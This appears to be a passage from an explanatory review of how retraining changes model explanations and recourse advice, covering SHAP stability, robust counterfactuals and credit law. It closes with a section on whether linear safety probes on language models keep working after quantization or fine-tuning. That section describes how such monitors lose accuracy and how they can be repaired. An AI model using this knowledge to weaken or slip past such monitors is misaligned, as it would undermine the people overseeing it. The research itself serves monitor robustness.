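Explanations can remain almost the same even after a large shift in the data. *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network at a 660-megawatt power plant. The network, trained on data from January, used six temperatures and two oxygen readings to predict the pressure difference across an air preheater, which warms incoming air with exhaust heat. By April, the distributions of the readings and the correlations between them had changed, and the network's errors stayed above twice their original level for three days in a row.

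Ashraf and colleagues updated the network in three ways: retraining all its layers, retraining only the last layer, and using an ensemble. The ranking of features by SHAP importance barely changed with any of these methods. The temperature of the secondary air leaving the preheater remained the most important feature, except for a brief period when little data from the new conditions was available and the primary air temperature gained importance.

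This result fits the theory better than it might seem to, because one feature was clearly more important than the others and the gap was large enough to persist despite some variation. The updates also started from the old network's weights and kept its structure, which should limit how far the explanations can move. Explanations would probably change more in a credit model that has dozens of similar features and is retrained from scratch.

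The researchers take the steady order as a sign that the network had captured how the equipment works. It could also mean that some of the updated networks had not fully adapted to the new conditions. The typical error after the updates ranged from 0.038, about the same as in the original tests, to 0.067, so some networks were noticeably less accurate than before even though their explanations were similar.

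## Can a model be retrained without changing its explanations?

A company can retrain a model so that its explanations change less, but every known method has drawbacks. Some methods reduce accuracy slightly, and others require dozens of extra models. All of them can also hide a change that users ought to see.

### Choosing a sequence of similar models

Teams usually pick the most accurate model at each update, however much it differs from the one it replaces. In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) instead choose a whole sequence of models together. If data arrive in $B$ batches and $D_b$ is all the data up to batch $b$, they look for models $f_1,\dots,f_B$ that solve

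$$\min\sum_{b=1}^{B-1} d(f_b,f_{b+1})\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(f_b,D_b)\le(1+\alpha)\min_f L(f,D_b)\ \text{ for every } b.$$

$L$ is a model's error, and $d$ measures how much two models differ. The team chooses $d$, which can compare weights, tree structures or feature importances. The tolerance $\alpha$ limits how much accuracy the team gives up. With $\alpha=0.02$, each model's error can be at most 2% higher than that of the best model for the same data.

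Searching all possible models usually takes too long, so the team trains a few candidates for each batch and picks one from each set. Suppose a lender wants the importance of payslips relative to bank deposits to stay steady. The table shows the payslips' share of the importance in each candidate, and $d$ is the difference between two shares.

| Training data | Most accurate candidate | Second candidate |
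|---|---:|---:|
| Batch 1 | 80% (error 10.0%) | 50% (error 10.1%) |
| Batches 1–2 | 30% (error 9.8%) | 60% (error 9.9%) |
| Batches 1–3 | 70% (error 9.5%) | 40% (error 9.6%) |

All six candidates are within a 2% tolerance. Picking the most accurate one each time gives 80, 30 and 70%, a total change of 90 points. The steadiest sequence is 50, 60 and 70%, a total change of 20 points.

Finding that sequence is a shortest-path problem. Each candidate is linked to the candidates for the next batch, and $d$ is the length of each link. The shortest path to the 60% candidate is 10 points long and starts at 50%, so the computer can discard the longer path from 80%. The shortest path to the 30% candidate is 20 points long and also starts at 50%. Extending these two paths gives a minimum total of 20 points to the 70% candidate and 30 points to the 40% candidate, so the computer chooses the path to 70%.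 Candidates with too much error are excluded. If the 60% candidate had an error of 10.3%, the best remaining path would be 50, 30 and 40%. With 25 candidates for each of ten batches, there are about 95 trillion sequences, but the computer needs only 5,625 distances.

The team deploys only the last model in each sequence and computes a new sequence when new data arrive. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that if both sequences start from the same model, the two deployed models differ by no more than the total change in both sequences. Their proof assumes that the distance between two models is never more than the total distance through a third. The squared differences they use for weights and importances can violate this assumption. For example, the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. The guarantee therefore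 doesn't cover those distances, but in a test of ten updates with XGBoost, the deployed models still changed about 12% less on average than with the usual approach.

The researchers summarize their results as a 30% gain in stability for a 2% loss of predictive power. Greater stability means a smaller total distance $d$. The table shows averages over three datasets (hospital records, yearbook photos and news headlines) with a 5% tolerance.

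| Model | Reduction in total change | Predictive power lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 34.1% | 0.6% |
| Decision tree | 29.1% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| Neural network | 43.5% | 0.3% |
| Average | 30.3% | 0.6% |

Raising the tolerance to 10% increased the average gain only to 31.2%, while the average loss rose to 1.9%. Most of that extra loss came from the neural network on the hospital data, which lost 15%.

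The hospital data cover 168,815 patients of a health system in Connecticut, where an XGBoost model predicts the risk that a patient will die or leave for hospice care. Bertsimas and colleagues report that they deployed their method in the hospital's production system, but their figures come from past records. They chose the sequence of XGBoost models to keep a built-in measure of feature importance steady. When they also checked SHAP values, the average change between successive models had fallen only from 0.086 to 0.081, about 6%. A team that shows SHAP values to doctors should therefore use them in $d$, because keeping another measure stable may not keep SHAP values stable.

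### Averaging explanations over many models

Caraker and colleagues average the explanations of many models and leave the deployed model unchanged. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains $M$ models with different random seeds. For each model, it computes the average absolute SHAP value of every feature, then averages these importances over all the models. If the difference between two features' importances is less than 1.96 times its standard error, the method reports a tie.

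Averaging over $M$ models divides the random variation by $\sqrt M$, so for an average gap $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the earlier formula for reversals becomes $\Phi(-|\mu|\sqrt M/\sigma)$. To keep reversals at 5% or less, a team needs

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

models. A gap of half a standard deviation takes 11 models, and a gap of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 120.

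The paper's summary says that averaging over 25 or more models reduces the flip rate below 1%, but its detailed results are less favourable. On synthetic data, pairs of correlated features changed order in 16–19% of comparisons with single models and in 3–4% with averages of 25. In the breast cancer data, the order of perimeter and area still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models. The flips stopped with 50 models, fewer than the formula predicts. Resampling the explanations of a single model didn't reduce the flips, because the variation comes from differences between models.

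To save computing time, a team can start with five models and add more only if some pairs remain uncertain. Caraker and colleagues estimate that this would take about 12 models on average instead of 25. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a fuller version of DASH that also restricts which features each model can use, so that the models differ more. This version can also average other kinds of attribution, such as LIME.

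One drawback of DASH is that it produces ties, though the order they replace was mostly random. A greater drawback is that its explanations may not match the deployed model. Suppose the lender's retraining produces the payslip model $2x_1$ half the time and the deposit model $2x_2$ the other half. DASH correctly rates the two features as equally important across such models. But if the lender has deployed $2x_1$, a refusal notice that cites deposits gives a false reason. DASH is therefore better suited to reporting which features generally matter than to explaining a single decision.

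The lender could remove this mismatch by deploying the average of all the models. Shapley values are additive, so the SHAP values of the averaged prediction are the averages of the individual models' signed SHAP values. The lender would then have to run, validate and maintain 25 models instead of one.

### Penalizing changed explanations

Matsuno changes the training itself, adding a penalty when the new model's explanations differ from the old model's. Measuring that difference requires a decision about what counts as the same explanation. The study uses four measures of agreement between the top $k$ features:

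- Feature agreement is the share of the top features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank.
- Sign agreement counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction.
- Signed-rank agreement requires the same rank and the same direction.

Suppose the old model's top three reasons are, in order, that an applicant's credit limit raises the risk, missed payments raise it and income lowers it. In the new model, the credit limit comes first but lowers the risk, income comes second and lowers it, and missed payments come third and raise it. Feature agreement is 3/3, sign agreement 2/3, rank agreement 1/3 and signed-rank agreement 0. A company could therefore truthfully report perfect agreement or none, depending on which measure it used.

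The score, called BCX, averages the chosen measure over the cases that both models predict correctly, since there is little reason to preserve the explanation of a mistake. Training cannot optimize the score directly because it jumps whenever two features swap places. The retraining method, BCXR, uses smooth substitutes. The most general one penalizes the distance between the two explanations:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(h_2(x),y)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\|E(h_1,x)-E(h_2,x)\|.$$

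The first term is the new model's average prediction loss. In the second, $E(h_1,x)$ and $E(h_2,x)$ are the old and new SHAP values, and $D_s$ contains the cases that both models predict correctly. A larger $\lambda$ makes the explanations more similar but usually makes the new model somewhat less accurate. Another version penalizes a feature from the old top $k$ only if it isn't clearly more important in the new model than every feature outside that list.

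Matsuno tested BCXR on eight datasets with 6 to 300 features, using small neural networks and the top five features. The old models were trained on 200 records and the new ones on 1,000, including the original 200. On all four regression datasets, the general penalty gave some of the best compromises between accuracy and agreement. When only a small loss of accuracy was acceptable, the penalties aimed at the top five features did as well or better. Of these, the ones that took signs into account worked best.

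On the two datasets with the most features (123 and 300), BCXR also made the predictions more accurate. The penalty may have kept the networks from fitting noise, a particular risk with so many features and so few records. The gain might therefore disappear for a bank with millions of records. BCXR needs a model and an explanation that training can adjust gradually, so it doesn't work directly with XGBoost.

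### Updating models that people can read

New data can change the splits of even a short regression tree. In *Stable Update of Regression Trees*, Blørstad, Lunde and Blaser (2024) penalize the new tree for moving away from the old tree's predictions. The prediction for a leaf becomes a weighted average,

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i\bigl(y_i+\gamma_i f_0(x_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i(1+\gamma_i)},$$

where the sums run over the records in the leaf, $y_i$ is the true value and $f_0(x_i)$ is the old prediction. If the true values average 10, the old tree predicted 6 and every $\gamma_i$ is 1, the new leaf predicts 8. The researchers also tried making $\gamma_i$ larger where the old tree was more certain.

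Blørstad and colleagues tested 121 settings on six datasets, doubling the training data at each update. All the penalized settings were more stable than an ordinary update, and on every dataset at least one was also at least as accurate. But they measured only the stability of predictions. Two trees can give almost the same predictions with different splits, and a loan officer reads the splits. They leave the stability of the tree's structure to future research.

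For additive models, a team can measure changes in structure exactly. Such a model adds up one curve per feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. Without those extra terms, the height of a feature's curve, measured from its average, is the feature's SHAP value. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) measure how far the curves move in an update:

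$$\text{MSS}=\sum_j\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[f_j^{\text{new}}(x_{ij})-f_j^{\text{old}}(x_{ij})\bigr]^2.$$

The full measure adds the same kind of term for each pair. The sizes of the terms show which features moved most. In one dataset of 163,212 policyholders, much of the change came from the curve for vehicle age, mainly among very old vehicles, where data were scarce.

Côté and Côté simulated updates on three car-insurance datasets, predicting the number of claims, the average claim and the total cost for each. One type of model they tested was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small trees. Starting training from the old model's predictions instead of from scratch halved the change in the EBM's structure in eight of the nine cases and increased it by less than 5% in the ninth. The loss of accuracy was below 1% in most cases.

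Keeping the old training settings also made the EBM more stable in most cases, and often reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. This fits Bensmail's finding that retuning a model can change its explanations. These two methods are the easiest to adopt of those tested so far, and both also made XGBoost's predictions more stable in most or all cases. The researchers simulated the updates instead of following real policies from year to year, so the loss of accuracy could be larger when the market changes.

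A model can also use a fixed set of rules for its explanations while the rest of it changes. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a short decision tree on the first batch of data and then freezes it. Each leaf is a rule that combines a few thresholds, such as "over 65 with low blood pressure". A neural network estimates which leaf a patient belongs to, and a final layer turns that estimate into a prediction. Later updates change the network and the final layer, but not the rules.

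The model predicted hospital deaths over successive periods with an AUC of 0.82 on current data and 0.78 on earlier periods. XGBoost, with the same access to stored examples, reached 0.81 and 0.76. These differences are small for an experiment with three runs, but they suggest that the fixed vocabulary did not reduce accuracy much.

The rules stayed fixed, but the explanations were sometimes wrong. Across the datasets, the network's top leaf matched the patient's actual leaf in 81–91% of cases. In the other 9–19%, the explanation named a rule that did not apply to the patient. Old rules can also fit new patients poorly. In the tests that ordered patients by age, the tree learned its rules from the youngest group and then applied them to people over 80.

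*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by using the same library of concepts in every training run. Staff can then compare two versions concept by concept, although the versions may weight the same concept differently.

### Replaying old data

Continual learning updates a model on new data without retraining it from scratch. A network trained this way often forgets what it learned earlier. Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored examples from earlier data into each round of training.

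In *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023) tested whether replay also keeps explanations stable. They trained networks in five stages, each with new classes of images, then compared their SHAP explanations of first-stage images with those of a network trained on all the data at once. On photos, replay brought the explanations for the first class 4 to 7 times closer to those of the comparison network, depending on the replay method. On handwritten digits, it roughly halved the difference.

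Speech recordings gave the opposite result. The researchers used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a recording step by step and carries information forward. Replay raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80–90%, but its SHAP values moved further from those of the comparison network. The problem disappeared when they used a recurrent network whose recurrent part stays fixed, or a network without recurrence, so they attribute it to training the recurrent part.

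The speech test compared only the total of the positive SHAP values, so it shows that the explanations changed in overall strength, but not whether the LSTM relied on different parts of the recording. Either way, good accuracy after replay doesn't guarantee stable explanations.

A model's performance can also fall more than its agreement with the frozen rules. When Cho and colleagues removed replay from their heart disease model, its AUC on earlier patients fell from 0.80 to 0.71, while agreement with the rules fell from 0.89 to 0.86.

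### When stability hides a real change

The main objection to all these methods is that they can suppress changes that should appear in explanations, such as a fraud detector's response to new tactics. Bertsimas and colleagues reply that their accuracy limit prevents this, because a model that no longer fits the data will exceed the limit and be excluded.

This works only if the change is large enough to affect the overall error. Suppose a lender has 100,000 records, and the latest 5,000 were created after fraudsters changed their methods. The best new model has a 10% error rate on both old and recent records. A candidate closer to the old model has a 10% error rate on the old records and 13% on the recent ones. Its overall error rate is 10.15%, within a 2% tolerance, so the lender could deploy it even though it makes 30% more errors on current cases. Applying the limit separately to recent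 data would exclude it.

The experiments only partly address the objection. The yearbook photos span 1930 to 2013, a period when fashions changed a lot, and the average loss of accuracy on the latest photos stayed below 1%. But the hospital data had no obvious shift, and Matsuno drew the old and new records from the same source.

There is also evidence that many changes in explanations do not reflect changes in the world. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that explanations of medical images changed during fine-tuning even for diseases that the model continued to identify correctly. Suppressing such changes does not hide corrections of earlier errors.

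To help tell whether a change in explanations is real or just noise, a team can train several models on recent data without the stability constraint and compare them with the stabilized model. If the unconstrained models are clearly more accurate on recent cases and have the same new top reason, the change is probably real and the team should relax the constraint. If they are no more accurate and their top reasons differ, the constraint is probably suppressing only noise.

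## What happens to reasons and advice already given to people?

When a lender retrains its model, some applicants still have refusal letters based on the old one. A letter may give a reason, such as low savings, or advice, such as "you would have been approved with an income of 57". The reason remains true of the old model because it describes a past decision. But a newer model may assess the applicant's next application, so someone who follows the advice may still be refused.

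### Why advice stops working

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 50, and the score is 0.6 × income + 0.4 × savings, with both measured in points. An applicant with 40 points for each scores 40. An extra point of income adds more than an extra point of savings, so the smallest change that leads to approval is raising income to 56.7. The lender rounds this up and advises 57, which gives a score of 50.2.

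While the applicant works towards that goal, the lender retrains the model, which now weights income and savings equally. The applicant returns with an income of 57 and savings of 40, scores 48.5 and is refused.

Counterfactual explanations are fragile in this way because they give the smallest change that would be enough. Following the advice takes the applicant just past the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can make that change insufficient. An income of 65 would have been enough for both models, but the applicant would have had to gain 25 points instead of 17.

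Reasons can mislead in a similar way if people treat them as advice. Meyer and colleagues give the example of an applicant who raises a low salary because the letter listed it as the main reason, but the updated model puts more weight on the credit score.

### Advice with a safety margin

Researchers call advice on how to overturn a decision algorithmic recourse. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, an early method for giving advice that survives retraining. It solves

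$$\min_{x'}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x'),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's current situation, $x'$ is the advised one, and $w$ are the model's weights. $\Delta$ is the set of weight changes under which the advice should still work. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the changed model is far from approving $x'$, $c$ measures the effort of getting from $x$ to $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that effort counts. The algorithm finds the weight change that raises the penalty most for the current advice, adjusts the advice to counter it, and repeats until the result settles.

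In the loan example, suppose the advice must still work if each weight changes by up to 0.1. The worst case is a weight of 0.5 for income and 0.3 for savings. The applicant then needs an income of 76, since 0.5 × 76 + 0.3 × 40 = 50. The required increase is 36 points, more than twice the original 17.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three datasets. For each, they generated advice from one model, then trained a second model on changed data and checked whether it would approve people who had followed the advice. The table shows the results for logistic regression, with ranges covering two ordinary methods. Cost is the total change in all features.

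| Change in the data | Ordinary advice still valid | Cost | ROAR advice still valid | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German credit records, with errors corrected | 53–54% | 0.9–1.0 | 94% | 3.1 |
| Small-business loans, with later years | 16–31% | 1.5–3.6 | 98% | 3.1 |
| Student grades, from another school | 29–43% | 5.3–8.4 | 67% | 10.9 |

Correcting errors in the German data invalidated almost half of the ordinary advice. Much more of ROAR's advice remained valid, but on that dataset it took about three times as much effort to follow. ROAR was also less reliable for neural networks, which it approximates with a simple linear model around each applicant. On the German data, 22% of its advice for a neural network failed even before the update.

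Later tests raised more serious doubts about whether people could follow such advice. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR changed at least half of the features, and that its changes were up to 30 times as large as those of a competing method. For one neural network, the average change was larger than the distance between the two most different people in the dataset.

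Part of this added difficulty comes from ROAR's search, which may not find the easiest robust advice. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives an exact method for models such as logistic regression. If the weight changes can add up to at most 0.1, the most damaging change applies the full 0.1 to the weight of the feature with the largest value. Each of the $d$ weights can go up or down, so there are only $2d$ cases, and a computer can solve each one exactly. In the loan example, this method lowers the required income from 76 to 68.

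Kyaw and colleagues compared the methods by "price", which combines the penalty for missing approval with the weighted effort. Under the same limit on total weight change, ROAR's price was 21–100% higher on the German credit data and 63–2,500% higher on small-business loans. Their argument that their method is also optimal for other measures of model change, such as straight-line distance, does not hold. For example, at an income of 68 and savings of 40, changing only the income weight by 0.1 lowers the score by 6.8 points, while spreading a change of the same straight-line length over both weights lowers it by 7.9.

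### Guarantees for equally good models

A fixed limit on weight changes includes many models that a lender would never deploy because they are inaccurate. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, instead look for advice that works for every model in an approximate Rashomon set. For a linear model with weights $\hat\theta$, they require

$$\hat\theta^\top x'-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x'^\top H^{-1}x'}\;\ge\;t,$$

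where $t$ is the score needed for approval and $\varepsilon$ is how much worse than the best model another model may be. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the error grows as the weights change. The first term is the current model's score, and the square root is the most that an equally good model could take off it.

Under this requirement, advice to change related features together is safer than advice to change only one. In the earlier example of payslips and bank deposits, models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) were almost equally accurate. If an applicant raises the payslip feature to 2 and leaves deposits at 0, the first model gives a score of 4 and the second gives 0. If the applicant raises both features to 1, both models give 2.

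Turbal and colleagues tested small neural networks on a diabetes dataset. ElliCE's advice worked for every retrained model in 98% of cases, compared with 86% for ROAR, but the average change it recommended was larger (2.15 versus 1.86). When they altered the network's weights to produce more varied models of similar accuracy, ElliCE stayed at 98% and ROAR fell to 31%, but ElliCE's average change rose to 3.22.

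The researchers also prove that, for linear models, covering a larger set of models always makes the advice harder to carry out. Their guarantee applies only to the approximate set, which they build from the original training data. For neural networks, the guarantee covers only changes to the last layer. A model retrained on very different data can fall outside the set, and the advice may then fail.

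### When updates keep coming

Most robust methods are designed for one limited update, but a lender may retrain its model several times before an applicant returns. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tested robust advice on models that kept learning from 2,000 new records. In simulated data with a steadily rotating decision boundary, only 29% of the advice was still valid at the end for logistic regression and 35% for a decision tree. With a second kind of drift, 71–75% was still valid, and with a third, nearly all was. A company therefore cannot set a single expiry date for all robust advice.

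Kostrzewa and colleagues propose repairing old advice. After every ten new records, their program checks whether the current model would approve the advised situation with at least 60% confidence. If not, one version of the method moves the advice a small step towards recent successful cases and, less strongly, back towards the person's original situation. This version kept 99–100% of the advice valid. The tests used simple synthetic data, so they do not show how well repair would work for real loan applicants.

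Repair also helps only if the applicant hears about it in time. In the loan example, the repaired goal would be an income of 60. Someone who has already taken a second job to reach 57 would have to raise their income by another three, and another update could change the goal again.

Advice can fail even if the lender never changes the model, because other parts of a person's situation can change while they follow it (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024, *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*). Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 57, but rising prices reduce their savings from 40 to 35. The original model now gives a score of 48.2 and refuses the loan. In the paper's simulations, robust methods failed more often as such trends became stronger. The paper's own method accounts for the trend, but it needs a good forecast of how people's circumstances will change.

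### Who should bear the risk of an update?

Robust advice makes the applicant do extra work to protect against the lender's future decisions. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this is unfair because advice is an implicit contract between lender and applicant. They also find that some applicants have to do more extra work than others. Equally good models tend to agree about profiles that are common among successful people in the data and rare among unsuccessful ones, so robust advice steers applicants towards those profiles. If most approved borrowers have permanent jobs, for example, the safest advice for a freelancer may be to get one, even if many freelancers repay their loans.

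Ganesh and colleagues tested three methods for making advice robust to model updates on 39 datasets. In most settings, advice that survived updates better also came with a larger gap in burden between demographic groups, where burden combines how hard the advice was to follow with how often a group was refused. These results are correlations from simulations in which everyone followed the advice perfectly.

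Their alternative is for the lender to train several equally good models at each update and deploy the one that keeps the most old advice valid. If a randomly chosen model would approve a particular applicant with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently chosen models would do so is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p=0.6$, having three models to choose from raises the chance that at least one keeps the advice valid from 60% to 93.6%. But the lender can deploy only one model for everyone, and a model that keeps one applicant's advice valid may invalidate another's. In the experiments, choosing from 10 models kept more advice valid, and choosing from 100 helped further. The gains were largest where about half of the advice had been valid before and small where almost none had been.

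Ganesh and colleagues expect this approach to help mainly people close to the decision boundary, not those who are very unlikely to repay. For an individual applicant, the formula supports that expectation only when $k$ is small. With 100 models, an applicant whom only 5% of models would approve has a 99.4% chance of being approved by at least one. Deploying a single model for everyone limits this effect, but a lender should still check that the model it chooses does not approve loans people cannot repay.

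A lender could also treat its advice as a promise. It would store the advised figures and approve the applicant if they reach them by a set date, whatever the current model predicts. The applicant could then aim for 57 instead of 76, and the lender would not need to keep the old model running. The promise would have to state what else must stay the same, since an applicant could reach the income goal while taking on large new debts.

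The cost to the lender depends on how much the model has changed. In the small-business test, advice from the better of the two ordinary methods was still valid in 31% of cases. Honouring all of it would have meant approving 69 of every 100 returning applicants against the new model's prediction. If the old model was wrong about their ability to repay, keeping the promise could hurt the applicants as well as the lender. A short deadline and a modest safety margin would reduce this risk without putting all of it on the applicant.

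### How users react to changed explanations

Loan officers and other staff who work with a model also see its explanations change. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied how such changes affect people who use a model to help them make decisions. They recruited participants online for three experiments and analysed valid data from 361, 394 and 412 people. The first group judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. The other two predicted whether borrowers would default.

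Each participant handled 15 cases, was told the model was being updated, and then handled 15 more. For each case, they made a first guess, saw the model's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and gave a final answer. After the update, some participants saw the same two features the old model would have given. Others usually saw one or two different features. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

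Changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often participants' final answers agreed with the model, but participants' opinions of the model did change in the two loan experiments. In one, the explanations switched from features that people considered irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to relevant ones, such as income. Satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations among those who saw the largest change. The other experiment made the reverse switch, and satisfaction fell by 0.39 standard deviations.

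Reported trust changed in the same directions, by 0.27 and −0.20 standard deviations, but both confidence intervals just included zero. The effects were clearer, at 0.52 standard deviations in each direction, among participants who had correctly learned how the old model worked. The mushroom experiment found no reliable effect on trust or satisfaction, probably because participants could not tell whether the new reasons made sense.

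Among participants who had understood the old model, those who noticed a larger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate. They had received no feedback on its accuracy, so a company should not take users' approval of new explanations as evidence that an update worked. The participants were advising on other people's loans, so the experiments do not show how applicants react when the reasons for their own refusal change.

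### What the law requires

US law gives refused credit applicants a right to reasons but not to advice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can include the reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. If the lender replaces its model before the applicant asks, it cannot take the reasons from the new model, because they must describe the factors the lender actually considered.

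Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender can list "length of residence" as a reason without stating how many more years would have been enough. Lenders must keep records of most consumer applications for 25 months. To explain an old decision accurately, a lender needs either the reasons it saved at the time or a working copy of the old model.

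The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. This wording suggests that the explanation should cover the model that made the decision, even if the company has since replaced it.

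The court said that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. A counterfactual explanation does this. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires organisations to explain some decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The requirement can apply even when a person makes the final choice, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right to an explanation applies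 only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, but those rules are in a different chapter from Article 86. Whether an applicant can already rely on Article 86 therefore depends on how the final timetable treats the definition of a high-risk system.

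None of Regulation B, the GDPR or Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires a lender to approve someone who followed advice from an older model. An applicant who wants that assurance needs an explicit promise from the lender, with a date and the exact conditions.

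## Do probes still work after a language model is updated?

Quantizing a language model usually leaves its probes working, but fine-tuning can make them much less accurate. The information they detect generally remains in the activations, though it may lie along a different direction, so a team can often repair an outdated probe without collecting new labels. An update can also raise the scores of harmless prompts above a fixed threshold, so a probe may produce many more false alarms even if it still separates harmful from harmless prompts well.

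### How an update moves activations away from a probe

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one fixed direction, $w$. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and $w=(1,0)$, so the probe's score is the activation's first coordinate. Before the update, the average activation is (1, 0) for harmful prompts and (−1, 0) for harmless ones. Individual activations scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the probe has an AUC of 0.92.

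Fine-tuning then rotates all the activations by an angle $\theta$. The harmful average moves to $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and the harmless average to $(-\cos\theta,-\sin\theta)$. The two averages are as far apart as before, but the gap between them along $w$ shrinks from 2 to $2\cos\theta$.

| Turn | Gap along $w$ | AUC of the old probe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
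| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −1.00 | 0.24 |

A small turn in the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts lowers the old probe's AUC only slightly. At 90° the probe does no better than chance, and beyond that it tends to score harmless prompts higher than harmful ones. A new probe along the turned direction would have an AUC of 0.92 at any angle.

Instead of training a new probe, a team can turn the activations back before the old probe scores them. After a turn of 60°, the matrix that does this is

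$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.87\\ -0.87 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which moves the harmful average from (0.5, 0.87) back to (1, 0). To find $A$, the team runs the same prompts through both versions of the model. If prompt $i$ has activation $a_i$ in the old version and $a_i'$ in the new one, the best matrix minimizes

$$\sum_i\|A\,a_i'-a_i\|^2.$$

The prompts don't need labels because the calculation only compares two activations of the same prompt. Two prompts are enough in this example, unless their activations lie on one line through the origin. With 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has 16.8 million entries and an unrestricted fit needs at least 4,096 prompts. A team with fewer prompts has to restrict the matrix, for example by allowing only rotations (the Procrustes method) or by penalizing large entries (ridge regression).

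An update can also shift every activation by the same amount. If all scores rise by 1, the AUC stays at 0.92, but a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless prompts now flags 9.2%. The probe needs a new threshold, but its direction can stay the same. In simulated data, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, found that resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost when the signal became weaker.

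### Quantization, fine-tuning and the four probes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained probes on two small open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and "refusal", which meant separating dangerous prompts from safe ones that only sound dangerous. Duan then applied twelve updates and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations.

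Five of the updates were forms of quantization. Three used LoRA to fine-tune the model on general instructions, safety data or examples of removing personal data, and another three merged those LoRA changes into the model's weights. The last used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model that is already quantized, for safety fine-tuning. Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma. With six layers and five probes per layer, this left 2,520 combinations, or cells.

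| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

LoRA did the same damage whether the software applied it separately or merged it into the weights, so the damage comes from the change to the model, not from how the software runs it. The cells are not fully independent, because they come from 84 combinations of model, probe and update, each repeated 30 times with different layers and training samples.

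Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps the activations similar. Varshney measured how far the direction between harmful and harmless prompts turned in a small Qwen model. Simulated 8-bit quantization did not detectably turn the direction, and 4-bit quantization turned it by about 15°, which would shrink the gap in the two-dimensional example by only 3%. Quantization can still damage an SAE's features.

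QLoRA's higher failure rate doesn't show that it is worse for probes than LoRA, because the QLoRA figure covers only safety fine-tuning, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data. Bakker and Louizos tested both methods on the same refusal data in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary probes lost 0.048–0.058 AUC after QLoRA and 0.051–0.081 after LoRA.

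The type of probe also made a large difference in Duan's results.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
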